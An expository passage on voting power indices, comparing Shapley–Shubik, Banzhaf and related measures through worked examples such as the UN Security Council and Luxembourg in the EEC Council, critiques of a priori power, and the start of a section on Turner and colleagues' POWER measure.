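| Dora and Emil, alone or with one 15-vote member | 4 | Dora, Emil |
| Dora and two 15-vote members | 3 | all three |
| Dora, Emil and two 15-vote members | 3 | Dora |
| Dora and all three 15-vote members | 1 | Dora |
| Emil and all three 15-vote members | 1 | all four |
| All five | 1 | nobody |

The Banzhaf index counts each member's critical memberships. Dora has 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 and Emil has 4 + 1 = 5. Finn has 2 + 1 = 3, because he is in two of the three coalitions that consist of Dora and two small members. Gita and Hal also have 3 each, so the total is 25. Shapley–Shubik weights the same memberships by coalition size, with 6/120 for coalitions of two or four and 4/120 for coalitions of three. This gives Dora (5 × 6 + 6 × 4)/120 = 54/120, Emil (2 × 6 + 3 × 4)/120 = 24/120 and Finn (1 × 6 + 2 × 4)/120 = 14/120. For Johnston,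 Dora scores 4/2 + 3/3 + 3 + 1 = 7, Emil 4/2 + 1/4 = 9/4 and Finn 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, out of a total of 12.

There are five minimal winning coalitions: Dora with Emil, Dora with any two of the three small members, and Emil with all three. Dora is in four of them, Emil in two and Finn in three. Holler's values are therefore 4/15, 2/15 and 3/15. Deegan–Packel gives Dora 1/5 × (1/2 + 3/3) = 3/10, Emil 1/5 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/20 and Finn 1/5 × (2/3 + 1/4) = 11/60.

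| Index | Dora (35) | Emil (20) | Finn, Gita, Hal (15 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Johnston | 0.583 | 0.188 | 0.076 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Holler (public good) | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.200 |

Emil has more votes than Finn, and any coalition that wins with Finn would also win with Emil in his place. Yet both indices based on minimal winning coalitions rank Emil below Finn. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) notes that these two indices can violate *monotonicity*, the condition that a player with more votes should have at least as much power. This happens because they count only coalitions that need every member to win. Dora, Finn and Gita need one another, so their coalition counts. If Emil takes Finn's place, the coalition still wins, but his extra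 votes make Gita unnecessary, so it no longer counts.

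## Shares of power and amounts of power

Felsenthal and Machover consider it a widespread error to think of voting power as inherently relative. The Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index are relative in the sense that their values sum to 1 under every rule. The absolute Banzhaf measure is not relative in this sense, because its total varies from rule to rule, but a player's value still depends on the other players. These two senses of "relative" therefore need separate tests.

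By the first test, a measure is *relational* if a player's value can change when the only change is in how many votes the other players have or how likely they are to vote yes, while her own votes and the quota stay the same. By the second, it is a *share* if all the players' values add up to 1 under every rule. A measure that is relational but not a share gives a *relational amount*, and one that depends only on what the player herself has gives a *non-relational amount*.

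Suppose Cleo gives her vote to Ben, which turns [51; 50, 49, 1] into [51; 50, 50, 0]. Ann could win with either of the others before, but now she needs Ben.

| Measure | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of votes | 50 → 50 | 49 → 50 | 1 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 → 1/2 | 1/6 → 1/2 | 1/6 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 → 1/2 | 1/5 → 1/2 | 1/5 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
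| Absolute Banzhaf | 3/4 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 0 | 5/4 → 1 |

The number of votes a member has is a non-relational amount. Ann has 50 votes whatever the others do with theirs, just as the warehouse manager had ten options however many the AI system gained. Ann's power falls under all three indices. Under Shapley–Shubik, Ben's gain of 1/3 equals the combined losses of Ann and Cleo, because shares must sum to 1. Under the absolute Banzhaf measure, Ben gains 1/4 while Ann and Cleo lose 1/4 each, so the members' total power falls.

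### From majority to unanimity

A change of rule can also reduce everyone's power. Suppose three members with one vote each decide by majority. A member is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so her absolute Banzhaf value is 1/2. If the committee switches to unanimity, her value falls to the 1/4 calculated earlier. Since the members are interchangeable under both rules, any symmetric share measure gives each member 1/3 before and after the switch.

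The difference grows with the size of the committee. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, a member is pivotal when the other eight split evenly, which happens in 70 of the 256 ways they can vote, so her value is about 0.27. If the committee requires unanimity, her value is 1/256, or about 0.004. Her share is 1/9 under both rules.

One might object that unanimity gives every member a veto, which hardly looks like a loss of power. Coleman's measures make it possible to see what each member gains and loses. Besides a member's powers to prevent and to initiate action, he defined the *power of a collectivity to act*, which is the fraction of all coalitions that win:

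A = (number of winning coalitions) / 2ⁿ.

If all members flip fair coins, A is the probability that a motion passes. A member's power to prevent action is then βᵢ/(2A), and her power to initiate action is βᵢ/(2(1 − A)). For the committee of three, these formulas give:

| Measure | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's share | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each member's absolute Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 |
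| Each member's power to prevent action | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each member's power to initiate action | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| The committee's power to act | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Under unanimity, each member's power to block has doubled, while her power to get something passed has fallen by more than two thirds. The absolute Banzhaf value is an average of the two, weighted by how often motions pass and fail, which here gives 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4. The veto adds little to the average because there is rarely a motion to stop. The fall from 1/2 to 1/4 applies to a member who is as likely to want a motion passed as defeated, so a member who is happy with the status quo could reasonably say that she has gained from the new rule.

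Shares and amounts can move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], in which the fourth member has no vote, with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], in which she has one. Each original member's normalised Banzhaf index falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because four members now have power instead of three. But each original member's absolute Banzhaf value rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because she used to need the support of both other voters and now needs only two of the other three.

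Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz give an example of the reverse in *I-Power and P-Power*. Under [9; 6, 4, 1, 1, 1], the largest member has 9 of the committee's 19 swings. If she permanently stops using one of her six votes and the quota stays at 9, the rule becomes [9; 5, 4, 1, 1, 1]. She and the second member then have 8 swings each, and the three small members have none. Her normalised index rises from 9/19 to 1/2, although her absolute value falls from 9/16 to 8/16. Someone who looked only at the normalised index would conclude that she had gained power by giving up a vote.

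This happens because she loses one swing while the committee as a whole loses three. Her Shapley–Shubik index is also a share, but it falls from 0.55 to 0.50, so being a share is not enough to produce the anomaly. Turnovec and colleagues recommend never using the normalised Banzhaf index without the absolute one.

Under [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's normalised Banzhaf index falls slightly, from 11/23 to 17/36, if she takes over one of the small voters' votes. Her absolute Banzhaf index rises from 33/64 to 17/32, so she gains power, but some of the others gain too, and her fraction of the larger total is smaller. In 1995, a similar example misled Felsenthal and Machover into concluding that the normalised Banzhaf index was unreasonable and that Shapley–Shubik was the only acceptable index, but they changed their minds three years later.

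### The Security Council

In real institutions, shares of power can be very unequal even when the amounts are small. In the UN Security Council, if every member votes yes or no, a winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Four or more elected members can be chosen in 2¹⁰ − (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) = 848 ways, so there are 848 winning coalitions.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council is critical in all 848 winning coalitions. The other fourteen members can form 2¹⁴ = 16,384 coalitions, so its absolute Banzhaf value is 848/16,384, or about 0.052. An elected member is critical only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. There are 84 such coalitions, so its value is 84/16,384, or about 0.005. Altogether, members are critical 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 times, and dividing each member's count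 by this total gives its normalised value.

Under the Shapley–Shubik index, an elected member is pivotal only if she comes ninth in the voting order and all five permanent members are among the eight before her. She comes ninth with probability 1/15, and 84 of the 3,003 possible sets of eight predecessors include all five permanent members. Her index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have about 0.019, which leaves about 0.196 for each permanent member.

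| Measure | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.167 | 0.0165 | 10 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.052 | 0.0051 | 10 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 0.099 | 10 |
| Power to initiate action | 0.027 | 0.0026 | 10 |

The two share measures differ by a factor of ten on how unequal the Council is, because one treats votes as independent coin flips and the other gives all members a common probability of voting yes. With a common probability, motions that nearly everyone supports are fairly frequent, and any permanent member can defeat such a motion alone, while no elected member can. With independent coin flips, such motions are very rare.

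Neither share measures the Council's power to act, which is only 848/32,768, or about 0.026. If every member flipped a coin, about one motion in forty would pass. A permanent member has a sixth of the swings, but its power to initiate action is below 3%. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the Council's original design had nearly immobilised it and that enlargement weakened it further. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of the permanent five, to pass a motion. Of its 2,048 possible coalitions, 57 were winning, so its power to act was about 0.028, slightly more than with fifteen members.

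These figures depend on the coin-flip model, however. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) describes a counterpart to Coleman's measure that uses the probabilities behind Shapley–Shubik. In a body of fifteen, each coalition of s members then has probability s!(15 − s)!/16!. Summing this over the 848 winning coalitions gives about 0.165, more than six times Coleman's figure. The Shapley–Shubik model can therefore also be used to measure how readily a body acts, but the members' indices do not show this because they always sum to 1.

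All these calculations also leave out abstention. Under the actual rule, a permanent member who abstains neither supports a resolution nor blocks it. Felsenthal and Machover complain that almost all of the literature on voting power has misstated this rule.

### Influence or a prize

In 1998 Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker argued that the two main measures of power are about different things, which bears on whether such a measure should have a fixed total. *I-power*, or power as influence, is a voter's ability to affect whether a motion passes. *P-power*, or power as a prize, is the share a voter can expect of a fixed benefit that goes to the winning side, such as ten ministerial posts being negotiated by a coalition. A council voting on a ceasefire normally has no such prize to divide.

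They argue that Penrose and Banzhaf set out to measure influence, while Shapley and Shubik wanted to measure a share of a prize. Shapley later wrote that in voting "the acquisition of power is the payoff". If the Shapley-Shubik index measures shares of a prize, its fixed total makes sense, because the prize is the same size however many people can affect who wins it.

Felsenthal and Machover give several reasons why a share of a prize cannot be the only notion of voting power. Some rules allow two groups with no members in common to win separately, and one prize cannot go to both. The theory assumes that players can make binding deals before the vote, which makes no sense for a secret ballot. It does not allow for abstention. It also gives a member the same power under majority rule as under unanimity.

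The reason they consider most important, which Coleman gave in 1971, is that the winners of most decisions have nothing to divide among themselves. A committee typically decides whether to take some action, and the consequences follow from the action and may affect everyone, including people who voted against it and people outside the committee.

Turnovec and colleagues reply that an index's origin does not determine its meaning. One can derive Shapley–Shubik without any prize, as the probability of being pivotal when members line up by how strongly they support a proposal. One can also turn Banzhaf's count into a rule for dividing a payoff by scaling the values to add up to the whole amount. They argue that if Shapley–Shubik measures a share of a prize, so does Banzhaf, and that both can equally well measure influence.

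I-power and P-power therefore do not correspond exactly to the two formulas. Felsenthal and Machover accept that Straffin's common-probability model turns Shapley–Shubik into a measure of influence, though they object to the model's assumption about voters. Kurz and Napel's roll-call result weakens that objection because it yields Shapley–Shubik even if the voters flip independent coins.

Even on a prize-free reading, Shapley–Shubik measures a share of power rather than an amount. Each roll call still has only one pivotal member, so the values sum to 1. Under unanimity, the pivotal member is the first to vote no, or the last to vote if everyone before her has voted yes. Each of three members is pivotal a third of the time, as under majority rule. The two rules differ in how often a member could reverse the result by changing her own vote.

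Turnovec and colleagues also question whether a committee's total power varies. The sum of the absolute Banzhaf values is the average number of members who could reverse the result. It is 10/8 for [51; 50, 30, 20] and 12/8 for [51; 45, 30, 25], but they doubt that the second committee is more powerful. In their view, a committee's power comes from its authority to choose between a proposal and the status quo, and neither the quota nor the weights affect that authority.

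They have a point about the sum, since the number of people who could reverse a decision does not obviously measure what the committee can do. A dictator's committee has a total of only 1, although it can pass anything the dictator wants. Coleman's power to act is a better candidate for that measure, and it also varies between committees. The argument for a constant total works only if keeping the status quo counts as an exercise of the committee's power, just as changing it does. This seems wrong for a committee that meets to respond to emergencies.

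A 1980 criticism by the political theorist Brian Barry shows how easily the belief in a fixed total spreads from one index to another. Barry attacked both indices because they make the power in a committee always sum to 1, apparently unaware that the normalised Banzhaf index came from a measure without a fixed total. He proposed a replacement in which a member's success is the sum of her luck and her decisiveness. Felsenthal and Machover point out that, for voters who flip coins, Barry's decisiveness equals Penrose's original measure of 1946, which is exactly half the absolute Banzhaf value.

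### Luxembourg and the paradox of new members

Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, showed that a committee member's power can rise when new members join, even though the newcomers dilute her vote. They called this the *paradox of new members* and found real instances in the US Electoral College and in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

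Luxembourg is the best-known example. The Council's weighted rule of 1958 was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], with Luxembourg's weight last. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other countries voting yes had exactly 11 votes. Their weights were all even, so this could never happen, and Luxembourg was a dummy despite having 1/17 of the votes.

When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the rule became [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2], with Luxembourg holding 2 votes. Its fraction of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it could now be pivotal if the other members in favour had 39 or 40 votes. No combination of them gives 39. All four large countries together give 40, as do any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands (four ways). Luxembourg therefore had five swings out of the 256 combinations of the other members' votes.

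When Greece joined in 1981 with five votes, the existing members kept theirs and the quota rose to 45. Luxembourg now needed the others to have 43 or 44 votes. They could reach 43 with 40 votes from the countries with ten or five, in any of thirteen combinations, plus either Denmark or Ireland. This makes 26 swings out of 512. Antonakakis and colleagues calculated the two shares in this table:

| Period | Luxembourg's votes | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf |
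|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–72 | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1973–80 | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 0.95% | 1.58% | 0.020 |
| 1981–85 | 2 of 63 (3.2%) | 3.02% | 4.10% | 0.051 |

Luxembourg's power rose both as a share and as an amount, so the paradox does not come from normalising. Montero (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members in the Council of Ministers*, also found it in a model in which members bargain over a fixed budget, so it does not depend on reading power as influence. Luxembourg's share of the votes, which is also a share measure, fell even though its power rose, because vote shares do not reflect which coalitions can win.

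The claim that Luxembourg was powerless before 1973 needs qualification. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that the simple weighted rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Otherwise, a decision needed 12 votes and the support of four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy together had enough votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. This gave Luxembourg one swing out of 32. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965.

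Mayer considers one more way in which Luxembourg might have had influence under the simple rule. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg cooperated closely, so he supposes that the three first decided among themselves by majority and then cast all five of their votes together. His figures make it possible to compare each country's power with and without this arrangement:

| Country | Shapley–Shubik, separately | Shapley–Shubik, with the bloc | Absolute Banzhaf, separately | Absolute Banzhaf, with the bloc |
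|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.188 |

Under Shapley–Shubik, everything Luxembourg gains comes from Belgium and the Netherlands, but under the absolute Banzhaf measure those two lose nothing and the three large countries also gain. This is because the bloc makes it easier to pass a motion. When the countries vote separately, eight winning coalitions contain all three large countries, and six more contain exactly two large countries with both Belgium and the Netherlands. With the bloc, two large countries need only two of the three small ones, so twelve coalitions replace those six. The Council's power to act therefore rises from 14/64 to 20/64.

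## Whether the indices measure actual influence

The figures for Luxembourg are calculated from the Council's voting rule, without information about what Luxembourg wanted, whom it usually sided with or who wrote the proposals. *A priori power* is power calculated from the decision rule alone. A player's *actual power* also depends on the preferences and habits of the people involved. Critics of the indices think that a priori power is a poor guide to actual power, and some doubt that it is worth calculating.

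### Voters are not coins

The absolute Banzhaf measure treats the other voters as independent coin flips. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested whether election margins fit this assumption. If n people flip coins, the typical gap between the fraction of heads and one half shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so large elections should be much closer, in percentage terms, than small ones. A state with four times as many voters as another should have margins half as wide.

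"Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work" plots the margin in every US state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 against the number of voters n, and fits a curve of the form cn^α. The exponent α would be −0.5 if voters decided by coin flip, and 0 if the number of voters had no effect on the margin. The best fit was −0.16, so quadrupling the number of voters narrows the margin by only about 20%. The paper repeats the analysis for both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. The exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5 every time, and the paper puts the general pattern at roughly −0.1.

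They attribute this to events such as a recession or a scandal, which move many voters in the same direction at once. To check this, they took the presidential votes by congressional district, shifted each year's national result to 50%, and assigned the districts at random to imaginary states. This removed all national, regional and state swings, and the exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters flipped coins.

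This result affects how many votes a large state or country should get. A citizen's power is the probability that her state decides the overall result, multiplied by the probability that her vote then decides the state. If a state's weight is proportional to its population n, its probability of deciding the result is roughly proportional to n. Under coin-flip voting, a citizen's probability of deciding her state is proportional to 1/√n, so a citizen of a state four times as large has 4 × 1/2 = 2 times the power. Penrose's square-root rule corrects for this. If percentage margins don't depend on size, the citizen's probability is proportional to 1/n and the advantage disappears, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. If margins are proportional to n^−0.1, the larger state's citizen has 4^0.1 ≈ 1.15 times the power. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are basically fair, and that square-root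 weights would give people in large states too little power.

They set the Shapley–Shubik index aside as a measure of spoils, but their finding fits it better than the Banzhaf index. Each of n equal voters has a Shapley–Shubik value of 1/n, and the chance of casting a decisive vote in real elections also appears to fall in proportion to 1/n.

Defenders of the indices usually argue that a priori power was never meant to describe behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, define it as the component of actual power that voters get solely from the decision rule. When the European Union gave France and Italy equal votes, it made them equal under the rule. It could not make them equally influential and did not intend to, much as equality before the law does not give everyone the same results. Dennis Leech, another defender, argues that every combination of votes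 should count because every voter has the right to vote either way.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a voting rule should ignore temporary political patterns. Nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because they are far from the political centre, for example. But they think a general rule should fit voting patterns that occur everywhere, and they point out that one can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. This seems a strong objection to the square-root rule, which is supposed to give real citizens equal chances of affecting a decision. It does not affect claims that do not depend on probabilities, such as the claim that Luxembourg was a dummy under the weighted rule of 1958.

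Evidence from smaller bodies is mixed. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) examined the German Pirate Party's online platform, where members could delegate their votes to one another. The standard indices underestimated the potential power of members who held many delegated votes, while an index that accounted for the voting bias in the data estimated it much more accurately. These members also exercised less power than they had, because they tended to agree with the majority.

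*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people with blocks of votes bargained in supervised chat rooms, in a set-up designed to leave vote trading as the main political force. Two standard indices tracked the power of the blocks, while other indices and plain vote shares did not. The experiment supports those two indices as measures of what votes are worth when little else matters, but it does not show how often that is the case.

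### Preferences and agendas

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, object that power indices leave out what governments want. They imagine a Council of seven governments with one vote each, where five votes pass a law. The governments' preferred policies lie at points 1 to 7 on a line from less to more European integration, and each government prefers policies closer to its own point.

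Seven governments can form 21 different coalitions of five, and an index that weights these coalitions equally gives each government 1/7. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would never pass a law without government 5, because 5 lies between 4 and 6 and so prefers any change that both of them prefer to the status quo. Only three of the 21 coalitions have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and 3 to 7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, 2 and 6 to two, and 1 and 7 to one, so counting memberships gives them 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 each, respectively.

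Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that the indices overstate the power of governments with extreme views. At the time, Germany and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, so every index gave them equal power, although most observers described the United Kingdom as isolated. The conclusion is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly, since a government in the middle can belong to every winning coalition because it likes what the others propose.

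Their objection about agenda-setting is more fundamental. Under the EU's consultation procedure, the European Commission makes a proposal, which the Council can accept by a qualified majority (here five of seven governments) but can amend only unanimously. Suppose the status quo is at 1 and the Commission wants more integration than any government does. It needs the support of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 will accept anything closer to 3 than the status quo is, so the Commission proposes a policy just short of 5. Government 5 gets almost exactly what it wants, while government 3 is barely better off than before. The Commission chose this policy even though it has no vote in the Council.

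A real case from 1989 was similar. The European Parliament wanted stricter exhaust standards for small cars than the Council had agreed. It threatened to reject the Council's text, which would have killed the law, unless the Commission adopted its amendments. The Commission adopted them. The Council could then pass the stricter text by qualified majority, amend it unanimously, or let it lapse. At least three governments sided with the Parliament, so the Council could not amend the text, and letting it lapse would have left carmakers unsure which standards to prepare for. A qualified majority reluctantly passed it. Nobody could have predicted the winners from the voting weights in the Council.

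In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis argue that no power index, however sophisticated, can take such procedures into account.

### Power as the sensitivity of the outcome

In *Strategic Power Revisited*, Napel and Widgrén (2002) accept that strategy and procedure matter but think a priori analysis has its own uses. Someone asking which voting weights would be fair should ignore governments' current preferences, because one election can change them. Someone estimating how much influence a country will have over the next few years should use whatever is known about preferences.

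They propose a measure that can serve both purposes. It compares the actual outcome with a *shadow outcome*, the one that would have resulted if a player had acted differently or wanted something else. Let λᵢ be player i's preferred policy and x* the outcome when everyone acts strategically. One version of i's power is then

∂x*/∂λᵢ,

the rate at which the outcome moves when i's preferred policy moves a little.

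Suppose three players choose a point on a line by majority, and the outcome is the middle player's preferred point. If she wants something slightly different, the outcome moves with her, so her power is 1. Slight changes in what the other two want make no difference, so their power is 0. These values apply only to this situation, and an a priori measure is an average over the situations that might arise. If the three preferred points are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each player is in the middle a third of the time and has an average power of 1/3. When there are only two possible outcomes, one can compare the result of a player's yes vote with that of her no vote. Averaging the difference over the other players' votes, treated as independent fair coin flips, gives the absolute Banzhaf measure. A different probability distribution over those votes gives the Shapley–Shubik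 index.

The consultation example is a harder test. With the status quo at 1, the Commission can go up to 2λ₃ − 1, which is 5 when government 3's preferred policy is at 3. If that policy moves to 3.1, the limit moves to 5.2. Government 3 therefore has a power of 2, even though it does not much like the outcome. The other governments and the Commission have a power of 0. The Commission already wants more integration than it can get, so wanting slightly more would change nothing. This looks wrong for the body that sets the agenda, because if the Commission preferred a policy at 4, it could propose that and get it.

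Napel and Widgrén also suggest a version that allows for large changes in a player's preferences. By this measure the Commission has considerable power, because the outcome would fall from about 5 to 1 if the Commission came to prefer the status quo. Napel and Widgrén leave open which shadow outcome is the right one, and in this example the Commission's measured power depends heavily on that choice.

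Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject the idea of basing a power index on preferences. They regard power as an ability that a player can have without using it, just as salt is soluble even when nobody puts it in water. On this view, a player's power depends only on the *game form*, meaning the actions open to each player and the outcomes those actions lead to. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, argues that giving up this view means giving up the idea of power as a potential.

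Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what a player can bring about depends on what others will do, and therefore on what those others want. They quote David Hume, who did not think himself in his enemy's power when he was unarmed and the enemy walked past with a sword, because fear of the magistrate restrained the enemy as firmly as chains would. They agree with Braham and Holler that how much a player likes an outcome does not measure her power over it.

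It helps to separate a player's own preferences from other people's. Braham and Holler seem right that Ann doesn't lose the ability to pass a motion by coming to dislike it. But if Ben and Cleo would never vote with her, it would be odd to say she can pass motions because the rule lets her win with either of them. Her own preferences can still matter indirectly, through how others react to them. Napel and Widgrén mention the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, whose options depended on what the US government believed he wanted.

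### Whether the theory predicts anything

In 2003 the economist Max Albert argued that the theory of power indices has no implications that evidence could refute. He called it a branch of probability theory that political scientists could safely ignore. Christian List's response, *The voting power approach* (2003), concedes that the theory is not empirical but describes it as a theory of measurement that can supplement empirical theories. By that standard, a definition of voting power, like a definition of inflation, does not need to predict anything by itself. Its value depends on whether theories that use it explain anything.

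In their reply to Albert, Felsenthal and Machover calculated that the Treaty of Nice's voting rule would sharply reduce an enlarged 27-member Council's power to act, and predicted that the Council would tend to get stuck unless it lowered its quota considerably. But they also say that the power to act can't be observed directly, because how often motions pass also depends on members' preferences. A Council that kept passing laws might simply contain governments that agree with each other. The prediction can therefore fail without refuting the theory, unless one adds an assumption about what governments want.

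Albert also questioned the *principle of insufficient reason*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. He objected that we can apply it in two ways. Twenty voters can vote in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, but the number of yes votes has only 21 possible values. If all patterns are equally likely, each voter in effect flips a fair coin. If all 21 totals are equally likely, a unanimous yes has the same probability as a ten–ten split.

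Ignorance about how people will vote does not by itself favour the Banzhaf index over Shapley–Shubik. Felsenthal and Machover think it obvious that one should count voting patterns, because twenty people can all vote yes in only one way but can split ten–ten in 184,756 ways. It may be irrational to bet on those two outcomes at the same odds, but the odds implied by coin flips are hardly better. They are about a million to one against a unanimous yes, and someone who knows nothing about a proposal's merits would be rash to offer them when all twenty people are voting on that same proposal. Treating all totals as equally likely corresponds to Straffin's common-probability model, which gives the Shapley–Shubik index. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, similarly complain that the results depend on how one divides up the possible states of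 the world.

### Success, luck and decisiveness

A player can get what she wants without doing anything to bring it about, so judging influence by results, as people often do, can be misleading. In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), Barry called this *luck*, defined as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in *Power and luck*). *Decisiveness* is how much trying increases the probability of getting what you want.

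In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae had proposed an index of success for voting bodies, the probability that the group's decision agrees with a member's own vote. Penrose had started from the same quantity. To derive the link he noticed between it and the absolute Banzhaf measure, take player i and look at how everyone else has voted:

- With probability βᵢ, the others have split so that i is pivotal. The outcome then follows her vote, so she succeeds for certain.
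- With probability 1 − βᵢ, the others have already settled the outcome. Her own vote is a coin flip that has nothing to do with theirs, so it matches the outcome half the time.

Her probability of success is therefore

rᵢ = βᵢ × 1 + (1 − βᵢ) × 1/2 = 1/2 + βᵢ/2.

In Barry's terms, the 1/2 is luck, which even a dummy has, and βᵢ/2 is decisiveness.

The argument requires only that i be equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the other voters. The others' votes can follow any pattern, as long as βᵢ is i's actual probability of being pivotal. But if i tends to agree with the others, i can often succeed without having any power.

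Under the rule of 1958, [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], Luxembourg can get its way as often as France does, although its vote never makes a difference. Suppose Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg always want the same thing, while France, Germany, Italy and this group of three each favour a motion with probability 1/2, independently of one another. Belgium and the Netherlands together have as many votes as France, so a motion passes when at least three of the four sides support it. France is pivotal when exactly two of the other three sides are in favour, which has probability 3/8, so it gets its way with probability 1/2 + 3/16 = 11/16. The same calculation applies to the group of three, so Luxembourg also gets its way with probability 11/16.

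Some proposed measures of power really measure success. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt's *strategic power index* of 1999 counts a player as more powerful the closer outcomes are, on average, to what she wants. Napel and Widgrén give a counterexample with three voters who choose among −1, 0 and 1 by majority, starting from a status quo of 0. The first voter always wants 0, and the other two are each equally likely to want any of the three. The outcome differs from 0 only when those two agree on −1 or agree on 1, which happens in two of nine cases. On average, the outcome is 2/9 away from what the first voter wants and 4/9 away from what each of the others wants, so she scores highest on the index. If she loses her vote and ties preserve the status quo, the outcomes stay the same and she still scores highest.

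In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) still defend the index, which combines preferences, rules and strategy. Napel and Widgrén agree that it is informative, but consider it a measure of expected success.

Separating luck from influence requires a model of what would have happened without that influence. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) compared what the European Parliament wanted with what it got. They found it rather influential under the co-decision procedure, but attributed some of its success to holding views similar to those of other EU bodies.

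Braham describes the extreme case of a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants but may have no power at all. The same could be true of humans who approve whatever an AI system proposes.

Barry called undeserved success luck, and Keith Dowding extended the idea to whole groups that do well because social structures favour them. *Power and luck* objects that "luck" explains nothing about such groups and makes a political arrangement look like an accident. On this view, power need not involve intention or intervention, so a group that gets its way without acting may still be powerful. The Banzhaf measure cannot settle this disagreement because it takes the players and the rule as given, regardless of who arranged them.

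### Players, decision and rule

Before computing any index, an analyst must decide who the players are, what they are deciding and which combinations of players can carry the decision. *Voting Power*, a survey chapter, starts from a comprehensive list of the relevant decision makers. This list is not always obvious even in a parliament, because treating parties as the players ignores differences in party discipline, as *Voting in the European Union* notes.

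The choice of which decision to model can change the result as much as the choice of index. Suppose a chair and two other members decide by majority, with one vote each. If the game models only the final vote, each has an absolute Banzhaf value of 1/2. But suppose only the chair can put a motion to the vote, and she never does so for motions she opposes. If the game includes this step, a motion needs the support of the chair and at least one other member. The winning coalitions are then the same as in [51; 50, 49, 1], so the chair's value is 3/4 and the others have 1/4 each, although all three still have one vote. This model leaves out the chair's choice of which motion to put forward, because a simple game contains only one proposal and the status quo.

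Formal rights are a natural basis for listing the players, but they leave out informal influence. Suppose one of the two ordinary members always votes as a consultant tells him to. The consultant has no seat, so he isn't on the formal list and has no power. If the analyst instead lists whoever actually determines each vote, the consultant has a value of 1/4 and the member has none. Neither index can be used to choose between the lists. The choice depends on whether the member could ignore the consultant's advice if he wanted to, and a record of votes in which he never did isn't enough to establish that.

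## Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's optimal value from a state shows how well it can achieve one goal, so their measure, POWER, averages optimal value over a probability distribution over the goals the agent might have. Computing POWER requires only this distribution and a description of a single agent's environment, whereas computing a voting index requires a list of players and a rule for combining their votes.

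### The formula

Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as the agent gives more weight to the future. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if γ is 1/2 and 100 if γ is 0.99. The definition of POWER corrects both:

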